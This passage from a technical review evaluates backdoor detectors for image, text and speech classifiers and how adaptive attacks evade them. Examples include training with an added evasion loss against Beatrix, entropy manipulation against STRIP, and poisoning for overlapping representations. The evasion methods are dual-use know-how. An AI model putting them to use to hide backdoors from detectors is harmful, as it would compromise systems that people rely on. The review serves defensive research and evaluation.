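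The new assumption is harder for an attacker to break, because a triggered image has to look normal at every layer where clean images have regular ranks. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could still do this by keeping triggered images among those of the target class at every layer. Abnormal ranks are also somewhat harder to detect in early layers, since even clean images have high and variable ranks before the network has sorted them by class.

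A backdoor added after training can also leave a normal-looking path. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) examines backdoors that a supplier adds while compressing a network by rounding its weights. The triggers were simple fixed patterns. TED flagged 62.6% of triggered images in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but only 9.9% in one trained on CIFAR-10 and 4.0% in another type of network on the same dataset. The proposed explanation is that rounding spreads the backdoor's influence over all the layers, so the rank never changes abruptly.

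Ranks also discard how far away the neighbours are. If the nearest dog is at distance 1 and the nearest cat at distance 2, the dog's rank is 1. It is still 1 if the distances are 100 and 101, although the image is now far from every clean example. To account for distance, Le and colleagues' TED++ estimates how far apart clean images of a class normally lie at each layer. If a new image is further than that from its nearest neighbour in the predicted class, it gets the worst possible rank.

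This change raised the AUROC on TaCT from 0.743 to 1 and the average over nine attacks from 0.870 to 0.992, using 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10. The distances so contained evidence that was missing from the ranks. On GTSRB, however, TED++ scored slightly lower than TED on SSDT (0.982 versus 0.9996).

Le and colleagues argue that a poisoned input's path always differs from a clean one's, and that no attack has yet made the two perfectly inseparable. A detector can fail even when the paths are far from inseparable, as TED did against Adap-Patch, because it relies on a particular measure and a limited number of clean images to find the difference.

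Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, place TED among the methods that assume abnormal behaviour leaves a detectable pattern in activations. They tested it on a language model whose training had penalised differences between clean and triggered activations. TED's AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.365 to 0.853 for three other activation-based detectors and 1.000 for their own method. Their method, which doesn't use activations, makes small changes to the network's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. It too assumes separability, because a triggered input must respond to those changes differently from a clean one.

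## What adaptive attacks are and what surviving one shows

Many papers report that a detector resists adaptive attacks, but they use the term for tests of very different severity. Gao and colleagues count general backdoor variants, such as large or transparent triggers, as adaptive to some extent, alongside one attack they designed specifically against STRIP. *BARBIE* uses the term only for attacks that make triggered and clean representations hard to separate. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists six "evade-adaptive" attacks, including the plain patch from *BadNets*, which predates both STRIP and Neural Cleanse.

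### Three meanings of "adaptive"

| What the attacker does | What they must know | What they must control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a kind of trigger that breaks a detector's assumption | The assumption | Often only some training data | TaCT against STRIP |
| Trains the network so that triggered images get normal scores on one detector's test | The test and the layer it uses | Usually the whole training process | A network trained to pass Beatrix |
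| Poisons the data so that triggered and clean representations overlap | That many detectors look for a difference there | Only some training data | Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend |

A new kind of trigger seriously tests a detector only if it removes the property that the detector measures. Gao and colleagues tried STRIP on five variants, and in four of them the trigger still overrode the image, which is what STRIP relies on. In one of these four, they gave a CIFAR-10 network ten triggers, each with its own target label. STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any label, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. When all ten triggers shared one target, it missed none. The fifth variant, the source-specific trigger, removed the property STRIP relies on, and STRIP failed on it.

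Training against one detector's test demands more of the attacker than poisoning for overlap and usually weakens that detector more, but it may not work against a detector that measures something else. Poisoning for overlap is less precise, but it could weaken several detectors at once, including ones the attacker doesn't know about.

### Why a published test gives the attacker a target

A run-time detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. An attacker who trains the network is already minimising a loss that makes the backdoor work, and can add a term for the score:

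$$L = L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda L_{\text{evade}}$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the scores of triggered images approach those of clean ones. If $\lambda$ is too small, the detector still catches the triggered images, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the network becomes inaccurate or the backdoor stops working.

The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's threshold. If triggered images have the same distribution of scores as clean ones, the detector will flag the same share of both at any threshold. For example, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images will also flag 1% of triggered ones. The attacker doesn't need the defender's clean images either, because other images of the same classes give similar statistics.

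The attacker needs the formula for the score, and the score has to change smoothly so that the training algorithm can calculate which adjustments lower it. The ranks in TED don't change smoothly, so Mo and colleagues had to use substitutes. The attacker also needs control of the training. A data supplier can change only the poisoned examples, and has to train a whole network to find out what each change does.

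STRIP, SCAn and Beatrix all estimate what is normal by running clean images through the suspect network. An attacker who trained that network can therefore also make triggered images look more normal, or clean images less normal.

### Entropy manipulation against STRIP

In their own attack on STRIP, Gao and colleagues added a trigger to 600 CIFAR-10 training images and gave them the target label, as in an ordinary attack. They then blended each triggered image with ten clean ones and gave every blend a random label. They wanted the network's predictions to be uncertain whenever STRIP blended a triggered image.

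The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.6%, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. The entropies of clean and triggered images now had similar distributions, so STRIP's threshold could no longer separate them.

However, the entropy of clean images was now always above 3.0, whereas its mean had been 1.11 with the ordinary backdoor. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32, so the network was giving every class nearly equal probability on every blend. Gao and colleagues conclude that a defender could detect the attack from clean images alone, and they found the same abnormality on GTSRB.

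The likely cause is the training data. Every blended image in it had a random label, so the simplest rule for the network to learn was that blended images have no predictable class, with or without a trigger. The abnormal entropy would then be a side effect of this way of building the attack, and a more careful attacker might avoid it.

The attack also defeated STRIP's original test. A second check, on whether the entropy of clean images is plausible, detected the attack, but that check requires some idea of what entropy a network without a backdoor would produce. Gao and colleagues had presented not needing a reference network as an advantage of STRIP. An entropy of 3.0 out of a possible 3.32 is suspicious even without a reference network, but 1.5 might not be, since the mean differed between two of their own CIFAR-10 networks (0.97 and 1.11). Costales, Mao and colleagues later reported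 in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that they bypassed STRIP by manipulating entropy, using an attack that alters a network's weights in memory while the network is running.

### Two attempts on SCAn

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn against a data supplier who knows the method. SCAn depends on $S_\varepsilon$, the covariance matrix of normal variation within a class, and an attacker who knew this matrix could predict how SCAn would split the target class. They first tested whether an attacker could estimate it by training substitute networks.

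They trained 100 networks on GTSRB with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random starting weights, and compared the matrices of all 4,950 pairs. The distance between two matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves. An estimate taken from a substitute network would therefore be about as wrong as a matrix of zeros.

This comparison may make the attacker's task look harder than it is. Suppose two networks compute the same two activations but store them in opposite order. The variances are 4 and 1 in one network and 1 and 4 in the other, with zero covariance in both. Treated as vectors, the two covariance matrices each have a length of about 4.1, and the distance between them is about 4.2. By Tang and colleagues' measure, neither matrix helps estimate the other. Yet SCAn's statistic $J$ is identical in the two networks, because the representations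 change order along with the matrix.

An attacker could therefore look for a trigger that gives a low $J$ in a substitute network and hope that $J$ is also low in the victim's network. The distances between matrices don't show how often that would work.

In the second test, Tang and colleagues searched directly for a trigger that SCAn would miss, starting from a random pattern. In each round, they poisoned GTSRB using TaCT, trained a network, ran SCAn, estimated how changes to the trigger would affect the target class's score $J^*$, and adjusted the trigger. The 10,000 rounds took a month on a machine with two graphics processors. The score did not decrease meaningfully.

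The size of the trigger hardly changed either, so the search may never have moved far from its starting point. A trigger on a 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Testing a change to each number separately would require training more than 3,000 networks for a single adjustment, so 10,000 networks would allow about three adjustments. Tang and colleagues' search method needs far fewer trials per adjustment, but its estimates are rough, and $J^*$ also varies by chance from one training run to the next. The failure is good evidence that this kind of search takes a lot of computation, but weak evidence that no such trigger exists.

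The search also changed only the trigger's appearance. Poisoning fewer images can lower $J$ too, and SCAn missed TaCT entirely on CIFAR-10 when Qi, Xie and colleagues did this.

### What control of training would change for SCAn

Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control training. A dishonest trainer would have a much easier problem, because they could compute $S_\varepsilon$ from their own network instead of estimating it. They could also measure the distance between triggered and genuine images throughout training and penalise it directly, which takes one training run instead of thousands.

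The squared distance $D^2$ can fall in two ways. Suppose a trigger raises an activation by 4 and the activation's normal variance is 1, so $D^2$ is 16. If the trigger raised the activation by only 2, $D^2$ would be 4. It would also be 4 if the trigger still raised the activation by 4 but the normal variance in every class rose to 4, because SCAn would then treat more of the shift as ordinary variation. Either change divides $J$ for the true division by four. The network must still separate its classes and recognise the trigger, which limits how far an attacker could reduce $D^2$, but no published figure gives that limit.

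The closest evidence comes from the input-aware attack, in which the attacker does control the training. SCAn did badly against it in Ma and colleagues' tests, although the attack was not designed to evade SCAn.

### A network trained to pass Beatrix

Ma and colleagues gave the attacker this control when they tested Beatrix. They began with the input-aware attack and added a term that compares the Gram matrices of a triggered image $\tilde x$ with those of a clean image $x_t$ from the target class, for the same four orders that Beatrix uses:

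$$L_{\text{evade}} = E\left[\sum_{p=1}^{4} \lVert G^p(\tilde x) - G^p(x_t) \rVert^2\right]$$

They varied $\lambda$ and tested the run-time detector on 500 triggered images and 500 clean images of the target class. The last two columns give the share of triggered images detected at two false positive rates (FPR).

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Detected at 5% FPR | Detected at 1% FPR |
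|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| GTSRB | 0.05 | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 98.1% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.5 | 93.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 79.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 81.0% |

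At a $\lambda$ of 5, the networks were useless, with accuracies of 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on GTSRB.

Ma and colleagues write that the true positive rate "slightly decreases" as $\lambda$ rises from 0.05 to 0.5. This is fair for GTSRB, where detection at a 1% false positive rate and accuracy on clean images each fell by about five percentage points, but wrong for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images that Beatrix missed rose from 12.8% to 48.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 points. If evading detection and reaching the target label are independent, the share of triggered images that did both rose from about 13% to 46%.

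The true decline is probably slightly larger, because the first row already includes a weak form of the attack. In the ordinary test on CIFAR-10, Beatrix detected 99.0% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 4.8%.

At a $\lambda$ of 1, Beatrix detected only 14.0% of triggered images on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues accept that it no longer works at this setting but point out that the network's accuracy also falls. An accuracy of 69.5% would alert most buyers. The 89.8% at the other setting might not, because a buyer would have to know that a clean network of this design reaches 94.5%, and Gao and colleagues' smaller clean network reached only 88.3% on CIFAR-10. Between the two settings, accuracy falls by 20 points and detection by 38. The published results include no settings in between, where an attacker would look for a better compromise.

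The added term is also poorly matched to what Beatrix measures. Beatrix accepts any Gram entry within ten median absolute deviations of the class median, but the term penalises every difference between two images, including ordinary differences between members of the target class. The term also depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations in the layer are halved, every Gram entry falls to a quarter of its value and the term to a sixteenth. Beatrix's scores stay the same, because it measures each deviation relative to the limit, and the next layer can compensate for the smaller activations with larger weights. Training could therefore reduce the term without making triggered images harder to detect. A better-designed term might achieve the same evasion with less loss of accuracy, so 51.7% is unlikely to be the worst an attacker could do at this level of accuracy.

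### Poisoning for overlapping representations

*BARBIE* uses the term latent separability for the difference between the representations of clean and triggered images. Activation Clustering, SCAn, Beatrix and TED all depend on it in some form, though they measure it differently. An attack that removed it would threaten all four, even if the attacker didn't use any of their formulas.

Qi, Xie and colleagues challenged this shared assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) with two attacks, Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend. *BARBIE* describes both as using counter-samples to keep triggered images from standing out in the representations, and as bypassing existing detectors that rely on separability. The same two attacks weakened TED in the tests of TED-LaST.

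The counter-samples have much the same effect as the cover samples in TaCT, so the representation of a triggered image keeps more of the image's ordinary features.

Some detectors can find a backdoor even when the representations overlap. In *BARBIE*'s experiments, ABS, which looks for single neurons that a trigger activates strongly, identified between 94.7% and 98.3% of networks with Adaptive-Patch backdoors on four datasets, with a false positive rate of at most 6.4%. It identified fewer than 9% of networks with source-specific patch backdoors on three of the same datasets. ABS's threshold came partly from networks with known backdoors, which gave it some help. Even so, Adaptive-Patch was much easier for ABS to detect than source-specific patches, while the reverse is true for detectors based on representations.

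Combining evasion methods does not always work. When *BARBIE* tried to make Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend source-specific, attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB were as low as 1.91% and 3.52%.

### BARBIE: measuring dominance instead of distance

BARBIE examines a network before use and does not check individual inputs. Its designers argue that an attacker can shrink the distance between triggered and clean representations but must still change the network's output, since that is the purpose of a backdoor. They therefore measure how strongly one representation controls the output when mixed with another.

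The method cuts the network at a middle layer. The first part turns an image into a representation $v$, and the second part, $f_c$, turns $v$ into a class. For a representation $v_b$ of class $b$ and another, $v_k$, of class $k$, the relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the prediction to $k$:

$$\text{RCS}_{b \to k} = \min \beta \quad \text{such that} \quad f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k$$

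Suppose $f_c$ is linear, $v_b$ gives class $b$ a score of 6, $v_k$ gives class $k$ a score of 4, and each gives the other class 0. The prediction changes from $b$ to $k$ when $4\beta$ exceeds $6(1-\beta)$, at $\beta = 0.6$. If a dominant trigger raised the score for $b$ from 6 to 18, the prediction would change at $\beta \approx 0.82$.

In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, the average scores for the classes of interest were 0.44 and 0.52 in a clean network. A universal trigger raised the average to 0.65. A source-specific trigger lowered it to 0.32, Adaptive-Patch to 0.35 and the input-aware attack to 0.17. The scores fell because these triggers work only with particular images and lose their effect when mixed with something else. BARBIE therefore treats both high and low values as suspicious.

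The defender needs no images. For each class, BARBIE searches for artificial representations that the second part of the network assigns to that class. It produces one set by maximising the class's own score, and a second by also suppressing the scores of all other classes, to bring out any contribution from a backdoor. It then computes the score for every ordered pair of classes, 90 for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for GTSRB, along with averages, differences and measures of how the scores are distributed. BARBIE treats a network as suspicious if these values fall outside the range found in known clean networks. The designers widen this range to reduce false alarms.

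BARBIE identified at least 99.6% of networks with Adaptive-Patch or Adaptive-Blend backdoors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. False positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 3.7%. BARBIE's designers set its detection limits using only clean networks, so the limits were not fitted to these attacks. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle, an earlier detector that also works without data, identified 59.5% of networks with Adaptive-Patch backdoors and 38.8% of those with Adaptive-Blend backdoors.

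They also designed two attacks. One penalises the distance between the representations of triggered images and those of clean images from the target class. The other spreads the representations of triggered images apart to make them harder to reconstruct. BARBIE identified at least 99.7% of the networks in every test of the first attack and 100% in every test of the second.

These results are less impressive than they look. The first attack minimises a distance, which BARBIE was designed not to use. The attack also seems to have made some backdoors easier to find, and an attack that raises the detection rate provides little evidence of a detector's resistance to evasion. BARBIE identified 94.8% of ordinary source-specific patch backdoors on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10, but 100% of those trained with the penalty.

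An attack aimed at the relative competition score would be more informative. Universal triggers push the average score above the normal range and more restricted triggers push it below, so a trigger of intermediate dominance might leave it within that range. The attack would also have to keep the other indicators within their ranges, which could be difficult. Neither of the two attacks was designed to do this.

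DRUPE, an attack on pretrained image encoders, was harder for BARBIE to detect than either. It narrows the distance between the distributions of triggered and clean representations. BARBIE identified 74.4% and 86.0% of the networks infected by DRUPE on two tasks, compared with 97.8% and 99.0% for BadEncoder, an older attack on encoders that does not narrow this distance.

### Isolate Trigger: searching away from the source class

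Sun and colleagues address a different weakness, arguing that earlier defences rely on features a trigger need not have, such as being small, being the only trigger, or being separate from the object in the image. Two of the attacks they test exploit this. CASSOCK makes the trigger overlap with the features of the source class, and the horizontal class backdoor ties the trigger to an innocent feature such as a smile.

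The Isolate Trigger method reconstructs triggers from the network and a few clean images. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that moves images towards a suspected target class. On face-recognition networks, this tends to produce the target person's face rather than the trigger. Isolate Trigger instead searches for a change that moves an image away from its own class, without specifying a target class, and records the class it ends up in. If images of one class repeatedly end up in the same other class, that pair of classes is suspicious.

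This reduces the influence of the target class's real features. It also avoids a separate search for every possible target, so Sun and colleagues estimate that it is faster by a factor equal to the number of classes, which would be 43 for GTSRB. It can identify pairs of source and target classes too, which Neural Cleanse could do only by searching every pair.

In a second step, the defender refines the pattern by training a separate network on clean data and comparing how strongly the two networks respond to different parts of an image. Sun and colleagues expect the strongest responses to come from the object's real features, weaker ones from the trigger and the weakest from noise, so they keep only the middle band of responses. They reconstruct the trigger within that band and retrain the network on correctly labelled images that carry the reconstructed trigger.

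In the reported tests, none of the six attacks evaded Isolate Trigger on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, even when attacks were combined or the trigger overlapped with the source features. But nobody designed these attacks specifically to defeat Isolate Trigger, so the tests show that it handles a range of known backdoors, not how it performs against an attacker who knows how it works.

Sun and colleagues offer an argument in place of such a test: an attacker can change what a trigger looks like but cannot do without one. That is true, but their method also relies on the network responding less strongly to the trigger than to real features. Their reason for expecting this is that attackers typically add a backdoor through brief fine-tuning after long ordinary training. In the input-aware attack, which is not among the six, the network instead learns its triggers and its ordinary task together. This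 weaker response may therefore be something an attacker can change, like the trigger's appearance.

### What a failed attack establishes

Consider every attack that a given attacker could carry out while keeping the network accurate and the backdoor effective. Call this set $A$, and let $\text{TPR}(a)$ be the detection rate under attack $a$. A defender facing a capable opponent needs to know the lowest of these rates, but an experiment measures only one of them, for some attack $a_0$:

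$$\min_{a \in A} \text{TPR}(a) \le \text{TPR}(a_0)$$

A successful attack therefore shows more about a defence than a failed one. The experiment on Beatrix proves that an attacker who controls training can get about half of triggered CIFAR-10 images past it, at a false positive rate of 1%, with a network that is still 89.8% accurate. A detection rate of 100% in another experiment would not rule out a different attack that lowers the rate, possibly to 0%.

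How much a failed attack should reassure a defender depends on whether it had a real chance of succeeding. The attacker should have optimised the quantity that the detector uses, and that quantity should have moved. The attacks on BARBIE did not optimise it, and Tang and colleagues' search for a trigger did not move it enough. The strength of the attack also matters, because a single setting may be too weak to evade the detector or too strong for the backdoor to survive. TED's survival of one attack is limited evidence because Mo and colleagues tried only one weight for it. Ma and colleagues raised $\lambda$ until the network collapsed. Their experiment is the most useful of these for a defender because it shows what an attacker must give up to evade the detector.

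A failed attack is also evidence only about attackers with no more access than the one tested. SCAn's results concern an attacker who supplies data, so a company that buys a finished network cannot rely on them.

It also matters who runs the test. The designers of STRIP, SCAn, Beatrix, TED and BARBIE all attacked their own detectors, and they had little reason to keep improving an attack once it had failed. For example, Gao and colleagues tried one version of entropy manipulation against STRIP, found that it left a visible sign and concluded that a defender could detect it. Within a year or so, an outside group reported getting past STRIP with the same general approach.

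Running several detectors together would make evasion harder, since a triggered image would have to pass all of them. But an attacker who knows the whole set can add a loss term for each detector. None of these experiments trained a network against two detectors at once, so the extra protection is still unmeasured.

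## What the detectors require and what their error rates mean in use

A defender cannot use some detectors that do well in papers, because they need access that the model's owner will not give or are too slow for a busy service. The table compares five detectors. The times per image come from Ma and colleagues, who ran three of the detectors on GTSRB with one graphics card and averaged over 1,000 images.

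| Detector | Access to the network | Clean data | Earlier triggered inputs | Time on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Output probabilities | Images to blend with the input | None | 0.04 s per image |
| SCAn | Representations | Images from all classes | About 50 | 13.58 s per image |
| Beatrix | Activations of a chosen layer | Images of every class, usually 30 each | None | 35 microseconds per image, with exclusions |
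| TED | Activations of many layers | Images of every class, about 20 each in the main tests | None | Not in this comparison |
| BARBIE | The whole network, cut in two | No images, but known clean networks | None | 92.65 s per network |

STRIP is the only one of the five detectors that works on a model behind a prediction service, and only if the service returns probabilities. TED needs the most access at run time. With 1,000 stored images and 18 layers, it computes 18,000 distances for each input. Le and colleagues assume a defender who has the complete model but lacks the resources to remove a backdoor from it.

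SCAn is slow because it splits the predicted class again each time an image arrives. At 13.58 seconds per image, SCAn would take 157 days to process a million images, compared with about 11 hours for STRIP. A defender could update the split less often, but the verdicts would arrive later.

Beatrix's published time leaves out most of the work. It excludes calculating normal ranges from clean images, which the defender does once in advance. It also appears to exclude running the network on the new image and computing the Gram matrices, since Ma and colleagues argue that both can happen during the network's ordinary prediction. STRIP's time has to include its extra predictions, so the published ratio of more than 1,000 to 1 is not a fair comparison. An ordinary GTSRB prediction took 4.6 milliseconds in the original STRIP experiments. Adding that to Beatrix's time would reduce the ratio to about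 9 to 1, although the hardware and networks differed.

BARBIE runs once per network and took 1.54 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 92.65 seconds on GTSRB, which has many more pairs of classes. The need for clean comparison networks is harder to meet. *BARBIE* used 60 per dataset in its main tests, all with the same design and training data as the suspect network. A model-sharing platform might have these, but someone who downloads a single network probably does not.

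Substitute clean networks trained on a different dataset work less well. When the clean networks were trained to classify pictures of clothing and the suspect networks were trained on CIFAR-10, the average detection rate fell to 78.7%, with a false positive rate of 5.7%. For three of the four source-specific triggers, the detection rate was between 43% and 60%.

### Detectors that need only the model's answers

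TeCo, a run-time detector from 2023, needs only the predicted label. Liu, Li and colleagues observed in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that a backdoored network's predictions on clean images are about equally robust to most kinds of image damage. When an image carries a trigger, the prediction stays the same under some kinds of damage but changes quickly under others.

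TeCo corrupts an image in 15 ways, each at five increasing strengths, and for each records the strength at which the model's label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers. With four corruptions, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.43, while a triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, for a score of 2.28.

Liu and colleagues report an AUROC about 10% higher than rival methods achieved across seven attacks, none of them source-specific. When they retested STRIP on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.973 for one universal trigger but 0.283, well below chance, for input-aware triggers.

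TeCo can compute its score without clean images, but a defender still needs some to choose a threshold with a known false positive rate.

TRIM also works without clean images or access to the network's internals, and it tries to remove the trigger as well as detect it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
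2. Set aside regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background.
3. Replace each remaining region in turn with plausible filling and ask the classifier for a new label.
4. Flag each region whose replacement changes the label, replace all the flagged regions together and classify the result.

To save time, TRIM keeps a numerical description of every region it has checked and reuses the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet still needed replacing.

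The table shows its results on triggers that vary between images.

| Attack | Success without TRIM | Success with TRIM | Clean accuracy without TRIM | Clean accuracy with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 3.6% | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 16.3% | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| VSSC (sample-specific objects), ImageNet subset | 91.6% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| Dynamic, ImageNet subset | 10.5% | 5.9% | 84.6% | 78.4% |

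The last row is weak evidence about TRIM, because an attack that succeeds 10.5% of the time on ten classes has hardly worked. Input-aware triggers were the hardest to remove. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that such patterns rarely match stored regions and are difficult to isolate. TRIM still did better than the three other defences they tested, which left success rates of 21.6% to 47.3%.

The main experiments cover attacks with one target label, all-to-all attacks and attacks meant to cause any wrong answer. None of them uses a source-specific trigger. The all-to-all attack comes closest, but its trigger works on every class.

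TRIM has one advantage over STRIP and SentiNet against source-specific backdoors, because it doesn't need the trigger to work on another image. If the administrator's sunglasses make the network output "CEO", replacing them should restore the correct name. However, TRIM stores its verdicts. Replacing the same sunglasses in anyone else's photograph changes nothing, so TRIM would record them as harmless and might then skip them when the administrator wears them.

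TRIM's settings also strongly affect accuracy on clean images. In a sensitivity test on the ImageNet subset, that accuracy was 79.1% without TRIM and ranged from 73.1% to 24.9% with it, depending on how similar two regions had to be for TRIM to reuse a verdict. A defender would need clean images to measure this loss.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

Most published error rates, including those in Ma and colleagues' run-time comparison, come from tests in which half the inputs carry a trigger. A service in ordinary use may receive very few such inputs.

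Suppose 100 inputs in a million carry a trigger, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 of the 100 triggered inputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are correct is

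$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

The base rate is the share of inputs that are triggered. The F1 score includes precision, so it also depends on the base rate. For the detector in this example, the F1 score falls from 99% in the balanced test to 1.9% in use.

The next table applies the same base rate to Ma and colleagues' results on GTSRB. The last three columns follow from the published precision and recall.

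| Detector and trigger | F1, balanced test | False alarms per million inputs | Correct alarms | F1, 100 triggers per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix, dynamic | 99.8% | 2,000 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Beatrix, universal | 98.1% | 37,300 | 0.27% | 0.53% |
| STRIP, universal | 91.9% | 18,600 | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| SCAn, dynamic | 75.3% | 379,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

For universal triggers, Beatrix scores higher than STRIP on the balanced test because it catches 99.8% of triggered images, compared with STRIP's 86.7%. When triggers are rare, STRIP scores higher because it raises half as many false alarms. Each result reflects a single threshold, and a stricter one might put Beatrix ahead again.

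For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. These tests are too small to establish a rate that low. The 0.2% used in the first row corresponds to about four false alarms in 2,000 clean images. A detector that flags none of $n$ clean images could still plausibly have a true false positive rate as high as $3/n$ (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing a rate below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm, and the whole GTSRB test set has 12,630 images.

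Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. In the first example, an alarm raises the probability of a trigger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A face-recognition system could respond by asking for a passcode, and 10,000 extra requests per million logins might be acceptable. If a car responded to alarms by ignoring the sign, it would ignore 1% of traffic signs, which would not be acceptable.

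Many alarms together can also be stronger evidence than a single alarm. If the million inputs were spread evenly over 43 classes, each class would produce about 233 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 15. Ninety-nine true alarms in the target class would stand out clearly. Real classes differ in how often they cause false alarms, so the defender would need to know the usual number for each class.

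The base rate also matters for TRIM, because TRIM alters images and can cause the classifier to mislabel clean ones. Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, but also reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 85.8%. If 100 inputs in a million contained triggers, TRIM would prevent about 94 successful attacks and add about 60,000 errors on clean images.

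For checks on whole networks, too, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common backdoors are. BARBIE's tests used equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks. If one in 100 networks on a sharing platform had a backdoor, a detector that caught all of them and had BARBIE's CIFAR-10 false positive rate of 3.65% would be right in about 22% of its alarms. These false alarms are easier to handle because a platform checks each network only once and can investigate the ones it flags.

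### What the 2025 review found about testing

False alarms matter most when no attack is under way. Yet a review by Abad and colleagues of papers from 2018 to 2025 found that most do not discuss what their defence does to a clean model. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. At AI conferences, about 48% of papers reported accuracy on clean inputs and about 65% reported the attack success rate. At security conferences, the figures were about 39% and 80%.

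The range of tests was narrow. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of network, usually from the ResNet family. They typically tried one to five attacks and compared their defence with five or six others. The five most common attacks and the five most common comparison defences all date from 2021 or earlier. STRIP is among the three defences most often used for comparison, so many newer detectors have been shown to improve on a method already known to fail on source-specific triggers.

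About 67% of the papers at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues count whether a paper includes a test against an adaptive attacker, so these shares don't measure how strong the attacks were.

They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defences, at their default settings, against five attacks on four types of network, and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several results. None of the five detectors in the first table was among the 16, and none of the attacks used a source-specific trigger.

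The experiments included SCALE-UP, which needs only the model's outputs. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate with SCALE-UP in place was 49% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and 84% when 20% was. SCALE-UP also reduced the average accuracy of the four clean networks from about 80% to 62%, presumably because it rejected many clean images.

When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A single run can therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

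## Detection in text and speech models

A text classifier assigns each passage to one of a few fixed classes, such as toxic or non-toxic, so source classes and target labels mean the same as they do for images, but the triggers are less similar. A fixed text trigger is a word or phrase. Dynamic triggers can be a writing style, a sentence structure or a suffix that a language model generates to continue the passage, so two passages with dynamic triggers may have no unusual word in common.

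These triggers vary with the input, but they are probably not strictly sample-specific. If a classifier has learned that poetic phrasing means "non-toxic", any poetic sentence should activate the backdoor. In that respect, these triggers are like Salem and colleagues' random patches.

### Beatrix on text and speech

Beatrix checks for unusual correlations between a network's features. Ma and colleagues tested it on two text triggers and one speech trigger. The text classifier was BERT, an early transformer, trained on toxic and non-toxic comments. Transformers process text through attention layers, which combine information about each word with information from the others. The speech network recognised ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop".

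| Trigger | Triggered inputs detected at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Look-alike characters in place of several letters | 89.8% |
| A generated sentence added to the comment | 75.2% |
| A 0.05-second burst of noise in the recording | 77.5% |

Beatrix had detected 99.0% of input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 at about the same false positive rate. Varying triggers cannot fully explain the drop, because the speech trigger was a fixed noise. The type of network may also matter, since Beatrix's Gram matrices suit convolutional layers and neither of these networks was an image classifier.

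Beatrix identifies an infected class by looking for an outlier among the classes. The text task has only two classes, so neither can be an outlier, and Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix only on individual comments. On the speech task, which has ten classes, Beatrix identified the infected class.

### CLIBE: changing the weights instead of the input

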